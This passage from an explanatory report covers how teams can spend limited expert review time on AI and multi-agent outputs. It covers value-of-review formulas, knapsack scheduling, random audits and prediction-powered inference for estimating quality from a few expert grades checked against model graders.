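With 3.1 times as many pull requests, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully before approving them.

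The share of pull requests that developers merged and the share they later reverted (undid) both stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues consider both measures weak evidence that the missing reviews did no harm. A steady merge rate means little when the review before merging has become more lenient, and the revert rate doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed or code that is hard to maintain. The researchers rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

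The study covers developers using coding assistants at one company with generous budgets for AI tools, not multi-agent systems specifically, but the same shortage will arise with any system whose output grows faster than its pool of reviewers. Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat AI-written code.

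AI-written changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but it found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

### What an hour of review is worth

The obvious approach is to review the outputs most likely to be wrong. But a review prevents harm only if it leads to a correction, and some errors matter far more than others. Four quantities therefore determine what a review is worth:

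- p, the chance that the output is wrong
- c, the chance that a review fixes it if it is wrong
- h, the harm if the error stays
- t, the time the review takes

Without a review, the expected harm is p × h. With one, it is p × (1 − c) × h, because the error remains only if the review fails to fix it. The difference is p × c × h. Expert time is the scarce resource, so the team divides by t:

value of a review = p × c × h / t

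Suppose an expert has two hours to review three reports. Report A is a forecast whose sources contradict each other, and resolving the contradiction would take days. Report B may contain a currency conversion error, which would be easy to correct. Report C advises a client on a large contract. The figures are invented, and harm is in thousands of euros.

| Report | Chance wrong | Chance a review fixes it | Harm | Hours | Value per hour |
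|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |

A team that ranks reports by value reviews C, even though C is the most likely to be right, and prevents an expected €1,600 of harm. If the team ranked by risk, it would review A and B instead and prevent an expected €680.

The estimates needn't be precise. C remains the better choice as long as an error in it would cost more than €4,250, which is less than half the estimate. The team can take p from expert grades of similar outputs, which is safer than using the grader's confidence. It can estimate c and t from its records if experts note how long each review took and whether they fixed the fault. Someone who knows how clients use the reports has to estimate h.

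### When the ranking wastes time

Ranking by value per hour can fail because a review is hard to split. If a fourth report, D, needs a six-minute check that prevents €200 of expected harm, it is worth €2,000 per hour and comes first. The remaining 114 minutes are too short for C, so the expert reviews B and then has 54 minutes left, which isn't enough for A. Reviewing D and B prevents €700 of expected harm, but reviewing C alone would have prevented €1,600.

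Choosing the set of reviews that prevents the most harm within a fixed time is known as the knapsack problem. A program can solve it by considering the outputs one at a time and recording the most harm that the expert could prevent in each possible number of minutes. If v is the harm that reviewing output k would prevent (p × c × h, without dividing by time), and t is its review time in minutes, then

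best(k, m) = the larger of best(k − 1, m) and best(k − 1, m − t) + v

The first option is to leave out output k. The second is to review it, if there is enough time, and use the remaining minutes as well as possible. For 600 reports and 40 hours of review time, this takes about 1.4 million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds.

Simple ranking is often good enough. If the expert works down the list and stops at the first review that doesn't fit, the loss is at most the value of that one review. That loss hardly matters when 80 half-hour reviews fill a week, but it can matter a lot when there is only time for a few long reviews in an afternoon. In the example, the expert could also work six minutes longer and review both D and C.

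The team also has some choice over how long a review takes. Suppose one hour on C gives a 0.6 chance of fixing an error, instead of 0.8 for two hours. The shorter review saves €1,200 on average and leaves time for B, which brings the total to €1,700, slightly more than a full review of C would save. The team can include both review lengths for C in the calculation and allow at most one to be chosen.

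### Repairable errors and serious errors

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose the same formula and test it on 720 short answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained one of five kinds of planted error. They set a budget of 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers, and counted every review as taking the same time.

| Share of wrong answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by value |
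|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Still exposed after repair | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Left unreviewed, weighted by harm | 0.549 | 0.668 |

There were 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Both rankings used nearly every review on a wrong answer, but they selected different ones. Ranking by risk selected about 43 that count as repairable in the benchmark, and ranking by value selected about 102. A random selection would have left 0.911 exposed after repair, so ranking by risk was barely better than chance on this measure. With a more accurate risk score, ranking by value had a smaller advantage, leaving 0.667 exposed compared with 0.767 for ranking by risk.

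The last row of the table is a serious objection to the method. Weighted by harm, more of the wrong answers went unreviewed when the researchers ranked by value. The reason becomes clear from the results for each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Chance of repair (c) | Harm (h) | Left unreviewed when ranked by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
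| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

The value ranking selected 56 of the 60 wrong numbers, which were easy to repair and among the least harmful errors. It selected none of the 60 answers with a distorted scope, such as those that apply a result to a wider group than the evidence covers. Park and colleagues gave these a low chance of repair because the evidence may show that a claim is too broad without showing exactly how to correct it.

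An expert who can't repair a wrong answer can still withhold it, but the benchmark gives no credit for this. If withholding counted as a full remedy, every wrong answer that an expert reviewed and recognised would stop doing harm. The two rankings would then leave nearly the same number of errors, and ranking by risk would leave less harm than ranking by value (0.549 against 0.668). The reported advantage of ranking by value therefore depends on giving no credit for withholding.

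Ranking by value doesn't always leave more serious errors unread, though. In a smaller test with 200 answers, a language model supplied the risk scores. Ranking by the full formula instead of those scores alone reduced the harm-weighted share left unreviewed from 0.688 to 0.643, and the share exposed after repair from 0.750 to 0.720.

A team can add withholding to the formula. If withholding a wrong output costs w, which is less than h, and the expert recognises every error, then

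value of a review = p × [c × h + (1 − c) × (h − w)] / t

If withholding a report costs nothing in the example of the three reports, reviewing A and B prevents €2,300 of harm and reviewing C prevents €2,000. The option to withhold helps most with A, which is probably wrong and hard to repair. If withholding costs €1,000 because the client has a deadline, reviewing A and B prevents €1,490 of harm and reviewing C prevents €1,960. The two choices prevent the same amount of harm when withholding costs about €390, so the team should review A and B only if its clients can easily do without a report.

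Park and colleagues also set the repair and harm values themselves, without measuring what reviewers can fix. Their separate rules for which answers count as repaired depend on the same kinds of error, which favours the value ranking. Each repair value is the product of two scores, one for how clearly the evidence identifies the fault and one for how clearly it determines the correction. Adding 0.2 to both scores removed the value ranking's advantage: it left 0.888 exposed after repair, compared with 0.881 for ranking by risk. With random changes of up to 0.3, ranking by value still did better in 84.3% of trials.

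No person reviewed the answers, and no multi-agent system wrote them. The formula applies to reports from several agents, but the repair values probably don't. A trace might help an expert find and fix an error, or the error might have spread so far that the report needs redoing, so a team should measure its own values. If its experts recognised 50 faulty interpretations last month, repaired 20 and withheld the rest, c for that kind of error is about 0.4.

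### Asking the expert about only some criteria

An expert doesn't have to judge every criterion of an output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study which criteria to send to a person when a model has already scored all of them. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking about one criterion is

β² × the variance in expert judgements that the model's scores don't predict

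β measures how strongly the part of the expert's judgement that the model can't predict affects the final decision. If the model rates every paper's clarity 0.2 points too high, the team can subtract 0.2 and an expert adds nothing. If the model gives nearly every paper the same mark for originality while experts' marks vary widely, an expert adds a lot, provided originality affects the decision.

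The researchers tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They split peer review into ten aspects and predicted each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini's aspect scores alone, the average error was about 0.70. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced it to 0.481, and the model's scores plus human judgements on three aspects reduced it to 0.475. For two other models, adding human judgements on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 of the result with human judgements on all ten.

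The three aspects were the same for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A team may therefore be able to give its experts a fixed list of criteria, which is much simpler than choosing new ones for each output. Two intuitive alternatives did worse. When people judged two aspects, choosing those on which they and the model were most likely to disagree increased the average error by 0.08 to 0.14 points. Choosing aspects by β alone, without considering what the model could already predict, was often worse than choosing at random.

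No reviewer worked this way in the study. A language model extracted the human judgements from published reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviews. When Tan and colleagues instead used one reviewer's judgements to predict the average score of the others, three aspects achieved 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test. A method that matches past reviewers may still miss errors, particularly when reviewers disagree as much as they do at NeurIPS. The method is worth trying on multi-agent reports, but the best three aspects may be different.

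Asking experts about fewer criteria may also save less time than it seems, because they still have to read the report. Suppose reading a report takes 30 minutes and judging each of ten criteria takes 3 minutes. Asking about only three criteria cuts the number of judgements by 70%, but it shortens the review by only 35%, from 60 minutes to 39.

The method also misses criteria that rarely matter but matter a lot when they do. It never selected ethics with the small budgets tested, because at most 3.8% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that a person always judges such criteria, which would take one more question per paper.

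### Several experts with limited hours

With several experts, the team also has to decide who reviews what. Always choosing the best person for each output can overload that person, and giving the remaining outputs to whoever is free can waste the best expert's time. Suppose two experts can each review one more report, and their chances of judging it correctly are:

| | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
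| Expert 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Expert 1 judges both reports, X and Y, more accurately than Expert 2. If the team starts with X and gives it to Expert 1, Expert 2 gets Y, and the expected number of correct verdicts is 1.55. Swapping the reports raises it to 1.80, because Expert 2 is almost as accurate as Expert 1 on X but much less accurate on Y.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to automate the choice of which cases experts review. One model estimates how likely an automatic verdict is to be right, and another estimates the same for each expert on each case. A program then assigns all the cases in a batch together, minimising the expected cost of errors while keeping each expert within their workload limit. The second model can learn from ordinary records in which only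 one expert judged each case.

The researchers tested the method on simulated bank account applications, some of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% and clearly outperformed the alternatives in five of six scenarios, while the sixth was inconclusive. Real experts may be harder to predict than simulated ones, and the model was trained on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, far more than most teams reviewing long reports will have. A small team can start with a table of which expert knows which subject and a weekly review limit for each person.

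### Results that other work depends on

An intermediate result can be more urgent to review than any finished report, because an error in it can spread through later handoffs. The error's expected harm is the harm it could cause in each output that uses the result, multiplied by the chance that it reaches that output's conclusion, then summed across those outputs.

Suppose six reports in a batch use the same market figure, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. An error would reach the conclusion of half of these reports and cost €2,000 in each, so the expected harm from a wrong figure is €6,000. An expert needs 15 minutes to check it and would fix an error 90% of the time:

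0.1 × 0.9 × 6,000 / 0.25 = €2,160 per hour

That is well above the €800 per hour for report C. Checking the figure also reduces the value of reviewing the six reports, so the team should recalculate the ranking afterwards. For example, if half of a report's 20% chance of being wrong came from the figure, the check lowers that chance to about 11%.

A team can measure how far an error would spread, which is difficult to guess. *Sherlock* (2025) plants faults at different steps of an agent workflow, measures how much each one changes the final output, and uses the results to decide where to place automatic checks. A team could use the same measurements to decide which steps an expert should review. *AgentEval* (2026) follows errors through a graph of which steps depend on which. Its advantage shrinks once more than about 60% of runs don't fit such a graph, so it is less useful for systems whose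 agents constantly change their plans. For those systems, the team can count from each run's trace how many later steps used a result.

### Why some reviews must be random

Even with a good ranking, experts need to review some outputs chosen without it. If the ranking underestimates the risk of one kind of output, experts rarely see that kind, so the estimate doesn't get corrected. The checkpoint system of Wang and colleagues has the same problem with errors that its first screen misses.

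In a hypothetical case, a ranking uses an estimate that reports on new regulations have a 1% chance of being wrong, but the true figure is 10%. Each batch has 800 reports that rank too low for review, and 100 of them are on new regulations, so about ten of those are wrong. Experts who follow the ranking never see them. An audit sample of 5% of the low-ranked reports would include about five on new regulations, and experts would find one of the errors every two batches on average. That is slow, but after a few months the team would have good reason to change the estimate.

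Random review is an inefficient way to find errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of 1,000 outputs with 20 defects, in which a proportional sample of 100 contains only two. A team that judged random review by the errors it fixed would soon drop it. Suppose the last hour of ranked review prevents €300 of harm and an hour of random review prevents €50. Moving two of 40 weekly hours from ranked to random review then allows €500 more harm a week. In return, the team learns where its ranking is wrong and can estimate the quality of all its outputs from the random sample.

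The team should draw the sample from the whole batch before ranking anything. To prevent overreliance, experts should not know which outputs are in the sample. They should also judge every criterion, even if they normally judge only three. Tan and colleagues recommend these full reviews because an AI system can repeat the same error unnoticed across many outputs on criteria that no person checks.

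The audit can also help a team judge its experts fairly. Alves and colleagues note that an expert who gets all the hardest cases will appear less accurate than those with easier ones. They suggest regularly giving every expert some random cases, which also provides data for updating how cases are assigned.

He and colleagues advise companies to monitor which code people no longer review. At the company they studied, no person had reviewed 32% of pull requests. Carefully reviewing a random sample of 50 of these could reveal bugs and poor design that the merge and revert rates don't show.

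## Estimating overall quality from a few expert grades

Expert reviews can catch bad outputs before release and measure the average quality of a system's outputs, but these uses need different samples. To prevent harm, a team reviews the outputs where a review is most useful. Those outputs aren't typical, so their failure rate doesn't represent the rest.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 reports, a model grader flags 100 as risky, and 40 of these are bad. The other 900 include 45 bad reports, so the true failure rate is 8.5%. Experts review 80 flagged reports and 20 others, chosen at random within each group. They typically find 32 bad reports in the first group and 1 in the second, which is 33% of the reports they reviewed. A team that reported this as the overall failure rate would overstate it almost fourfold.

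If the team knows how likely it was to select each report, it can correct this by dividing each result by that probability. A flagged report had an 80 in 100 chance of review, so each one reviewed stands for 1.25 reports, while each unflagged report reviewed stands for 45. The estimate is then 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 45 = 85 bad reports in 1,000, which is correct. But it is imprecise, because finding none or two bad reports among the 20 unflagged ones, instead of one, would change it to 40 or 130. If the experts had reviewed only flagged reports, the others would have had no chance of selection, and no weighting could recover their failure rate. The audit sample avoids this problem by giving every output the same known chance of selection.

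### Correcting the automatic pass rate

Averaging the model grader's verdicts over all outputs takes no expert time, but the average includes the grader's mistakes. For example, a grader that passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones would give a system with 60% good outputs a pass rate of 65%, and a system with 90% good outputs 87.5%. It overestimates the worse system's quality and underestimates the better one's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the share of good outputs at which the bias changes direction, which is 80% for this grader.

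Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of grade. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

estimate = average automatic grade over all outputs + average of (expert grade − automatic grade) over a random sample

The second term measures and removes the grader's bias. For an average, this is an old technique from survey sampling, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Their framework extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

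Suppose a multi-agent system has produced 10,000 outputs, of which the model grader passes 80%. Experts grade a random 200. All figures are invented.

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Model grader: fail | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

In 12% of the sample, the grader passes an output that the expert fails, and in 2% it fails one that the expert passes. The correction is therefore 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.10, which brings the estimate to 70%.

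The expert grades alone also give 70%, but with more uncertainty. Their variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the standard error is √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The differences between expert and grader vary less, because 86% of them are zero. Their variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the automatic grades add a little uncertainty of their own:

standard error = √(0.13/200 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.026

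That is 2.6 points, which would take about 315 expert grades to match without the automatic grades. Each expert grade is therefore worth about 1.6 expert grades used alone. The gain comes from correcting for unrepresentative samples. If the 200 outputs are unusually good, the automatic grader usually passes more of them too, and the formula subtracts much of the excess.

A poor grader can make this formula worse than ignoring the grader altogether. If the grader passed 80% of outputs at random, the 200 expert grades would be worth only about 113. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

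estimate = average expert grade in the sample + λ × (average automatic grade over all outputs − average automatic grade in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is practically the original formula, and with λ = 0 the grader has no effect. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of grades are correlated. Here it is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points and gives the 200 grades the precision of about 345. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased. Calculating the weight from a small sample adds some noise.

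A team can also calculate how many expert grades it needs for a given precision, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this. In the example, an interval of plus or minus 3 points requires about 600 expert grades with the original formula and 900 without the automatic grader.

A very small sample of expert grades can give an unreliable estimate. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that correction methods became unstable below 200 expert grades, although it tested them on regression coefficients, which are harder to estimate than an average. Even 200 grades are too few to measure rare faults. Like kappa, the method treats the expert's verdict as correct.

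### Dividing the sample into strata

A team can get much of the same benefit without a correction formula by using the automatic grades to choose the sample. It uses those grades to divide the outputs into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and has experts grade a random sample from each. It then weights each stratum's expert pass rate by its share of all outputs.

In the example, the obvious strata are the outputs that the grader passed and those that it failed. The team samples 160 from the first and 40 from the second. If the experts' verdicts match the table, the estimate is

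0.8 × 136/160 + 0.2 × 4/40 = 0.70

The standard error is 2.5 points, the same as with the best weight. Both methods use the grader's verdict to remove the same chance variation, so adding the correction to the stratified estimate would not reduce the error further here.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with real grades. The researchers used three datasets of human preferences between responses, along with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported the answers 19 question-answering systems gave to 1,000 questions. These weren't multi-agent systems, but a team would grade a research report on the same criterion. The researchers estimated the overall result from a quarter of the human grades and compared it with the result from all of them.

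Dividing the answers into ten bands by automatic score cut the average squared error by a third to two-thirds for most of the 19 systems. On the preference data, the reduction was 7% to 38%. After banding, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5% of the error. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with score bands, sampled in proportion to their size, and a weighted average of the human grades. This seems the right default for a small team because it is simple and hard to get wrong.

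*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) suggests dividing agent outputs into strata by the tools used, the kind of question or the subagents involved, because a model grader may judge some of these groups much more accurately than others. Dividing by subagent suits intermediate results, since each comes from one agent. A final report may contain the work of several subagents, so it is better to divide reports by kind of task.

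With too many strata, each gets too few grades. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 grades were split among 40 strata, and 30 of the strata got only two each. Halving the number of score bands gave a more accurate estimate.

### Grading more where the model is unsure

A confident and accurate grader leaves an expert little to correct. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore give an output a higher chance of expert grading when the model is unsure about it. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each correction by the probability of selecting that output. In the form that *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) gives, the estimate for N outputs is:

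average automatic grade + (1/N) × sum over the graded outputs of (expert grade − automatic grade) / selection probability

In the same invented case, the grader has low confidence on 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs and gets 40% of them wrong. It has high confidence on the other 8,000 and gets 7.5% of them wrong, so its overall error rate is again 14%. The table shows three ways to spend about 200 expert grades.

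| Grades on unsure outputs | Grades on confident outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (plain random sampling) | 160 | 2.6 points |
| 75 (close to the best split) | 125 | 2.4 points |
| 180 | 20 | 5.0 points |

Using the grader's confidence carefully helps slightly, but relying on it too much nearly doubles the error. In the last row, each confident output had a 1 in 400 chance of being selected, so a single mistake found among them counts as 400 and moves the estimate by 4 points.

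Overconfident automatic graders cause this problem. Liu and colleagues set the number of human grades in each score band by how uncertain the automatic scores were. The squared error fell by up to 50% for 13 of the 19 systems but rose by up to 72% for the other six. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top band were almost 1, so the rule cut that band's human grades from 25 to 5, even though people had accepted only 77% of its answers.

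Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, reduce the danger by mixing active with uniform sampling and relying less on the confidence scores when they are poor. They design the mixture so that it never does worse than uniform sampling. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their data, it beat its own uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple score bands for only four.

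A team might also use its first expert grades to decide where to collect the rest. This can bias the result, because the early grades then affect their own weight in the estimate. Liu and colleagues tried this with an ordinary average of the grades in each band. The estimates were off by up to 1.8 points on average, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods in this family assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, though some newer ones allow it to.

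### Savings measured on agent outputs

Martinon and colleagues tested these methods on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between a user and a single AI agent. Experts judged that the agent's behaviour created a security risk in 52.5% of them, while the model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put the rate at 65.5%. The researchers ran 1,000 repetitions, revealing 100 expert labels in each.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval | What 100 expert labels were worth |
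|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| Correction with a tuned weight | 13.7 points | 143 |
| Active sampling | 13.5 points | 148 |
| Correction within five strata | 13.1 points | 157 |

A team would need 30% to 36% fewer expert labels for the same precision. The interval from the grader alone was only 6.6 points wide, but its centre was 13 points too high.

The best method used the five application areas, such as finance and programming, as strata. Martinon and colleagues did not test the strata without the correction, so some of the gain may come from the strata alone. They advise at least 50 expert labels per stratum, but 100 labels over five strata average only 20 each. Even so, the intervals in this test were about as reliable as they should be.

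The formulas work for several agents as well as for one, but they may not save the same amount of expert grading. That amount depends on how closely the automatic grades follow the expert's, and a long report assembled from many handoffs may be harder to grade than a short conversation.

### The factor-of-two limit

Savings of this size are close to what theory allows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that automatic grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed if four conditions hold:

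- The expert and the automatic grader both give each output a pass or a fail.
- The expert grades come from a uniform random sample, with independent draws.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the two sets of grades, with no model of how individual tasks differ.
- The grader agrees with the expert on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the share of outputs that are good.

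The last condition formally describes a grader that is no more accurate than the system it grades. Such a grader agrees with the expert no more often than one that passes every output.

The proof uses the correlation ρ between the expert's grades and the automatic ones. However many outputs the grader covers, one expert grade can't be worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Under the fourth condition, ρ² is at most 0.5, so this is at most 2. In R-Judge, ρ was about 0.59, so the plain correction's value is at most about 1.5.

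The limit doesn't apply to the invented case with 10,000 outputs, because the grader agrees with the expert on 86% of outputs and only 70% are good. Even so, each expert grade there can be worth at most 1.75 expert grades used alone. Suppose the system improves until 90% of its outputs are good, while the grader still agrees with the expert on 86%. If the grader wrongly passes 6% of all outputs and wrongly fails 8%, the automatic grades become nearly useless for this purpose, because each expert grade is then worth only 1.09 used alone.

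Dorner and colleagues also give a limit for better graders. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, each expert grade can be worth up to 4 expert grades used alone. With a tenth as many mistakes, it can be worth up to 20. The actual gain can be far lower. In their tests, which covered multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies but not agents, pass-or-fail grades made an expert grade worth more than 2 only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

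The limit matters most when the agents and the grader run on the same model. If the grader sees only the finished answer, judging it may be about as hard as producing it. A multi-agent system that searches for hours should be right more often than one call to its own model, or there would be little reason to pay for the extra tokens. The fourth condition then probably holds, and the team should plan on saving less than half its expert grades. Shared errors reduce the saving further. If the grader shared all of the agents' errors, ρ would be close to zero and the automatic grades would save almost nothing.

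The same model can still be a useful grader where checking is much easier than doing the work. Comparing a claim with the page it cites takes far less skill than finding the page, so the grader may make far fewer mistakes than the agents did. Dorner and colleagues expect automatic grading to cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half in such cases, and also where a team has enough data to train a specialised grader. Stratified sampling might also help to exceed that factor of two, but in their tests the correction rarely more than doubled the value of expert grades from a stratified sample.

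### Comparing versions and checking repeatedly

Since every new estimate needs fresh expert grades, a team may be tempted to measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for every later system. The standard correction is

(automatic pass rate − false accept rate) / (pass rate for good outputs − false accept rate)

Suppose a grader passes 85% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones when a team tests it on a single agent. The team then builds a multi-agent system with much longer traces, on which the grader passes only 45% of good outputs and still passes 10% of bad ones. If 70% of the new system's outputs are good, the grader passes 34.5% of all outputs. If the team corrects this pass rate using the old error rates, it will estimate that only 33% of the outputs are good.

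A drop that large may be realistic. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three model graders of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of traces but only 18% to 48% in the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat that analysis, and they caution that length alone may not be the cause. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, reusing one set of error rates produced estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Auditing a random sample of each agent's outputs kept the average error below 0.3 points.

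Sampling methods should also be tested on how often they identify the best system, because a method can estimate most systems more accurately and still pick the wrong winner more often. Liu and colleagues found this with the score-based quotas, which chose the wrong system in 14.2% of trials with 100 human grades per system, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

An ordinary 95% interval is meant for a single look at the data. If a team updates its estimate after every batch, each new interval is another chance to miss the true value. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits that recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 outputs. Only 53.5% of the audits produced intervals that all contained the true value. With a confidence sequence, a method designed for repeated looks, 99.5% did, but the intervals were wider. The method's guarantee holds only while the agents stay the same,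 so the team has to start a new sequence whenever it updates the system.
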